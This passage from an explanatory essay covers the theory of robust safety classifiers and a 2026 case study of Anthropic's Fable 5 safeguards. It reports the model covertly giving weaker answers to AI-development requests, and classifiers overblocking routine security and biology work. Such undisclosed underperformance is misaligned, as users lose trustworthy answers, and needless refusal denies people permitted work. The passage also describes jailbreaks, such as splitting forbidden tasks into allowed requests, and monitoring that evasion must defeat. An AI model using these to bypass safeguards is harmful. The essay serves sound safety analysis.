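No cleverer combination avoids the problem. If the strong clue is right with probability $p$, and a classifier makes errors on a share $\delta$ of ordinary inputs, its accuracy under attack is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

| Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Highest possible accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.9% |
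| 99% | 19% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

The 19% limit follows from the 5% of cases in which the strong clue is wrong. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes mistakes on at most 1% of all cases, which is a fifth of that 5%, so it must follow the weak clues over the strong one at least 80% of the time. The attack makes the other 95% of cases look the same, with the weak clues contradicting the strong one. The classifier still follows the weak clues at least 80% of the time, but they are now wrong. It therefore gets at most 20% of that 95% right, which is 19% of all cases.

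This conflict could arise when a content classifier judges intent. A professional tone or a stated job may be useful evidence in ordinary traffic, but an attacker can fake both. If the classifier ignores them, it will probably block more real researchers.

Tsipras and colleagues say the conflict comes from the data in their example and disappears if the strong clue is always right. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) similarly attributes the conflict to shortcuts in the training data and recommends using features that actually cause the correct label. If a request's meaning determines whether it is harmful, an attacker can't change that meaning without giving up the request, so a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust.

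### How many parameters does robustness take?

A classifier can also be too small to fit its training data without becoming unstable. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered models with $p$ parameters that learn from $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions. They measured instability by the Lipschitz constant $L$, the most that a model's output can change for each unit of change in its input. If a model fits its training data so closely that it reproduces some of the random errors in the labels, then, ignoring constants and logarithms,

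$$L \ge \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

With a million examples in 100 dimensions, a model with a million parameters has an $L$ of at least about 10. Lowering that limit to 1 takes 100 million parameters ($nd$), while fitting the examples without regard to stability takes only about a million ($n$).

The proof assumes that the parameters aren't extremely large and that the data satisfy "isoperimetry", meaning that a smooth function gives nearly the same output on most inputs. Any one smooth function is therefore very unlikely to match a set of random labels, with a probability of at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ distinct functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

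Applying this to real data requires guessing how many dimensions the data really vary in. Bubeck and Sellke estimated that robust models for ImageNet would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time. They called this kind of comparison highly speculative. For text, the right number of dimensions is even less clear.

Later work has changed some of the assumptions:

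- *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) found that for general data, about $n$ parameters may be enough.
- Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, extended the law to classifiers that give only a yes or no, using the average distance from an input to the nearest one with a different decision. Fitting the data with a large average distance again takes about $nd$ parameters.
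- *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removed the limit on parameter size for common two-layer networks, at the cost of a logarithmic factor. Bubeck and Sellke had already shown that three-layer networks with unlimited weights can break the law.
- Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, extended the law to data with more extreme values than a bell curve produces, sometimes in a weaker form.

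A model that meets the law's minimum size may still be easy to attack. This fits Howe and colleagues' finding that larger classifiers weren't reliably harder to beat. A developer may also be able to avoid the limit by stopping training before the classifier starts to reproduce errors in the labels. Bubeck and Sellke point to experiments in which stopping early helped.

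## What happens when a strict filter meets real users and real attackers?

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's strictest classifiers blocked enough harmless work to annoy many users, and a reported bypass still led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5, the model they protected. Anthropic released the model on June 9 and withdrew it three days later. It brought the model back on July 1 with an even stricter classifier, then spent the next two months loosening its classifiers.

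### A wide margin and a weaker substitute

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and at launch only a small group of vetted cybersecurity partners could use it. Anthropic built Fable 5's classifiers to catch requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set a much larger safety margin for cybersecurity than in any earlier launch, and it blocked almost all biology requests.

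A short calculation shows why a weaker substitute makes a wide margin easier to justify. Let $p$ be the chance that a request is harmful, $C$ the cost of blocking a harmless request, and $H$ the harm that Fable 5's answer would add to what the weaker model provides. Blocking does less damage on average than allowing when

$$pH > (1-p)\,C,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C}{C+H}.$$

If one harmful answer is as bad as 10,000 mistaken blocks, the system should block any request with more than about a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful. If blocked users get a slightly weaker answer instead of a refusal, a mistaken block might be only a tenth as bad, and the threshold should drop to about one in 100,000.

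Anthropic reported at launch that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes correct blocks, so it isn't a false-positive rate. It also can't be compared with the 0.05% Anthropic reported for an earlier system, because that figure is per exchange, not per session. If a classifier flagged 0.1% of exchanges independently, about 5% of sessions with 50 exchanges would contain at least one flag.

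In July, Anthropic published a list of the cybersecurity requests that it meant to block and to allow.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, breaking into a client's system with permission | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
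| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, responding to an attack | Allow, though some will fall inside the safety margin |

### Complaints and a hidden safeguard

Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 sent his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. Anthropic lists incident response as benign. Lee described only his first tests, but if they were typical, the classifier's decisions depended mostly on the subject of a request and little on its purpose.

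In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic also lost some goodwill among paying customers. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

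A safeguard that users couldn't see caused the angriest reaction. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) traced the dispute to a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, where a developer reports its safety tests. When someone asked for help with advanced AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models, Fable 5 would deliberately give a weaker answer without saying so. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

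Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden limit "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, described it as "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own AI research while hindering everyone else's. Anthropic apologised the day after launch and said it would make the safeguard visible. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

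Hiding a block does help against attackers, who learn less from an attempt if they can't tell whether it failed. But harmless users also can't tell that they were blocked, so they may rely on a bad answer when they could have rephrased the request or used another model. The company also loses the complaints that would help it find false positives.

### The suspension

Soon after the launch, the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the technique got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

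The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune, 2026). An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Scoop*, 2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government had provided only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak.

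At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone.

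Lutnick's letter said officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was simple and that other available models could do the same things. Officials replied that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, Fortune (2026) reported. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. An Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

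When Anthropic later tested its argument, several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

These tests are good evidence that the reported answers gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. They don't show how much the technique could do, because a method that works for an easy vulnerability might also work for a hard one. But to support the claim that the bypass gave access to Mythos 5's full abilities, the government would need an example that weaker models couldn't match. Anthropic said on June 12 that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result.

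The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26, and withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and to report significant jailbreaks quickly.

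When Fable 5 returned on July 1, its new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said the remaining answers weren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies only to this technique, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a different one. Anthropic considered the bypass minor, but the classifier that fixed it also flagged more harmless coding and debugging.

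### Was the order proportionate?

Anthropic argued that every model on the market has narrow jailbreaks, so withdrawing models because of them would stop nearly all new releases. The company had a commercial interest in this argument. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

Some outside commentators also criticised the order. The software developer Willison (2026) called it "nuts". The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that export controls depend on being able to track and inspect physical goods, which is impossible for a model that people use over the internet. The legal journal Just Security pointed out that the government hadn't published the order, the reason for it or its legal basis.

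The process was also unusually quick. A fuller version of the Reuters story on teiss reported that the government relied on a 2018 law about exporting emerging technologies. A person close to Anthropic said that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and didn't have to.

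The government's best defence is that it tried a milder measure first. If Sacks is right, officials imposed controls only after Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw the model. By Anthropic's own account, the model could also find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people if its safeguards failed. Waiting for a full investigation could have given hostile governments several weeks to use it.

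On the public evidence, though, the order seems disproportionate. Anthropic has described only outputs that much weaker, freely available models could produce, and the order took Fable 5 away from all its users for nearly three weeks. Researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre later examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

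### Grading a jailbreak

The dispute was partly about how serious a jailbreak has to be before a company or government should act, and there was no agreed way to decide. Anthropic has since proposed a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

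Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The sum of the scores determines a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 whatever its other scores would have been.

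Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it before then would have been severe. Today the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0, because every security scanner can detect Log4Shell.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would probably rate CJS-0 too. But the rule behind that rating is the same argument Anthropic had just made against the government's order. Officials could accept the scale and still score the technique higher, because they believed it unlocked more than Anthropic thought it did.

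Comparing each jailbreak with what other available models can do also has a drawback, because the same jailbreak gets a lower rating as competitors release stronger models, even if those models have poor safeguards. Every company could then excuse its own jailbreaks by pointing to its competitors' models. But the comparison makes sense when deciding whether to withdraw one model, since withdrawing Fable 5 does little to stop an attacker who can get the same help from Kimi K2.7.

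### Making the classifiers less strict

For biology, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail. It asked internal and external experts for comments and retrained the classifier on the revised rules. In Anthropic's tests, the August 7 update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%.

People who ask about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork should benefit most. Fable 5 still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so professional researchers gained much less. The 85% drop in fallbacks also mainly reflects how broad the original rules were. A classifier that blocks almost all biology can trigger far fewer fallbacks after a change without getting better at judging difficult cases. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement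 doesn't give the miss rate before or after the change.

Anthropic loosened its cyber safeguards with Fable 5.1, released on September 1. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’* reports a 60% reduction in false positives, while Axios reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. These are different measures, because interventions include correct blocks. Axios also reports an 85% cut in biology interventions, which almost certainly comes from the August change, since Fable 5.1 launched with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

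According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5.1 has a wider safety margin in cybersecurity than Fable 5 because it is better at hacking. It still produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, though its classifiers trigger more often than those of Opus 5. False positives fell partly because Anthropic now lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. Fable 5.1 still blocks the same search in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely to have only the compiled version.

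Anthropic now allows much of what the June bypass achieved, though it still forbids working exploits. The retrained classifier of July 1 blocked a technique for finding vulnerabilities, but two months later a more capable model would look for vulnerabilities in source code on request.

Anthropic is trying to find out who is making requests that are risky in the wrong hands. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted biologists access to Claude models with looser biology safeguards. A similar programme for cybersecurity covered Opus 5 in September, and Anthropic planned to add Mythos 5.1. Vetting lowers $p$ in the formula above, so it can be worth answering a known laboratory's request even if the same request from a stranger is worth blocking. But researchers without a well-known employer may find it hard to get verified, and a stolen verified account is more valuable to an attacker.

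### Claims and demonstrations

Shortly after Fable 5's launch, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak and published screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only public information. It said Pliny had persuaded the model to continue despite its own refusals, which doesn't disable the separate classifiers.

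Screenshots are weak evidence here, partly because a conversation that starts with Fable 5 can continue with Opus 4.8. Anthropic said its review of recent usage found no dangerous bypass, but outsiders can't repeat that review.

Before launch, an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic's definition was also demanding. It described a universal jailbreak, in a footnote to the launch post, as one that lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards.

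For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports no evidence of a *critical-severity* jailbreak. This is a weaker claim than finding no universal jailbreak, because a critical one must be easy to find and use as well as universal. Among outside testers, Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak in about 74 hours, which by the rule of three suggests only that finding one takes more than about 25 hours on average. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information for none of 100 harmful queries and two of 100 dual-use ones.

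Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. In ten of them, the testers had split a forbidden task into requests that Anthropic's rules allow. Four of these led to a working exploit, each time with help from a less capable model. The attacks took a lot of manual work, and each approach suited only one task. Anthropic says it expects weaker models could have done as well alone. In June, it had tested a similar claim by running the weaker models.

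A more recent complaint concerns a jailbreak that may never have been fixed. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), relaying an article in IEEE Spectrum, reports that a security researcher and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found seven jailbreaks in July, two of which worked on Claude. Anthropic marked them as resolved. The researcher says that one of them later worked again with the same prompts, and that Anthropic didn't answer emails about it. These jailbreaks targeted the chatbots' built-in protections, so they may not have had to get past a separate classifier. If the claim is true, Anthropic could have caught the problem with little effort by rerunning every reported jailbreak before each release.

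### When one exchange gets through

Anthropic says it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak. It aims to make the remaining ones slow and expensive enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. So how reliable the classifier needs to be depends on how many exchanges an attacker needs. If each harmful exchange has an independent 10% chance of getting past the classifier, an attacker who needs one answer has a 10% chance of getting it on the first try, while one who needs five has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting them all without triggering a block.

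This helps only if somebody acts on the blocks, and a single block is poor evidence against a user. Suppose harmless users have 300 exchanges a month each and the false-positive rate is 0.05%. About 14% of them would get at least one mistaken block in a given month, but only about one in 2,000 would get three or more. A company could reasonably review accounts after three blocks in a month, and an attacker searching for a jailbreak would usually reach that number quickly.

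The calculation fails when false positives cluster. A biology student using Fable 5 in June could have triggered three blocks within minutes and looked much like an attacker. An overly strict classifier therefore makes account monitoring less useful. The August changes probably made it easier to spot people who were trying to get around the safeguards.

A company has to store exchanges to look for patterns across them. Anthropic stores all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar capability for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and from other companies' platforms. It uses this data to find new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and to identify false positives. The company says it doesn't train models on the data, logs every time an employee looks at it, and deletes it after the 30 days in almost all cases.

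Monitoring can stop an attacker partway through a long project, but it can't take back an answer that was dangerous by itself, and attackers can switch accounts.

Everyone loses some privacy, including businesses that would otherwise have had a provider keep none of their data. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns that the 30-day period matches the one in a White House order on sharing new models with the government, which brings safety monitoring closer to possible government access. The match isn't evidence that officials read customers' conversations, but Anthropic has promised to tell the government about significant patterns of misuse, so some of what it learns from monitoring will reach officials.

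Anthropic acknowledged in June that the policy had hurt it with customers. In September, it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would keep the data in storage that the customer controls. Axios reports that this is meant to protect privacy as effectively as keeping no data, while still letting Anthropic act against misuse. ITPro reported that business customers would get it later in the year. A dishonest customer would have a reason to tamper with the records, so the system's value against attackers will depend on whether Anthropic can inspect the records without the customer's help.
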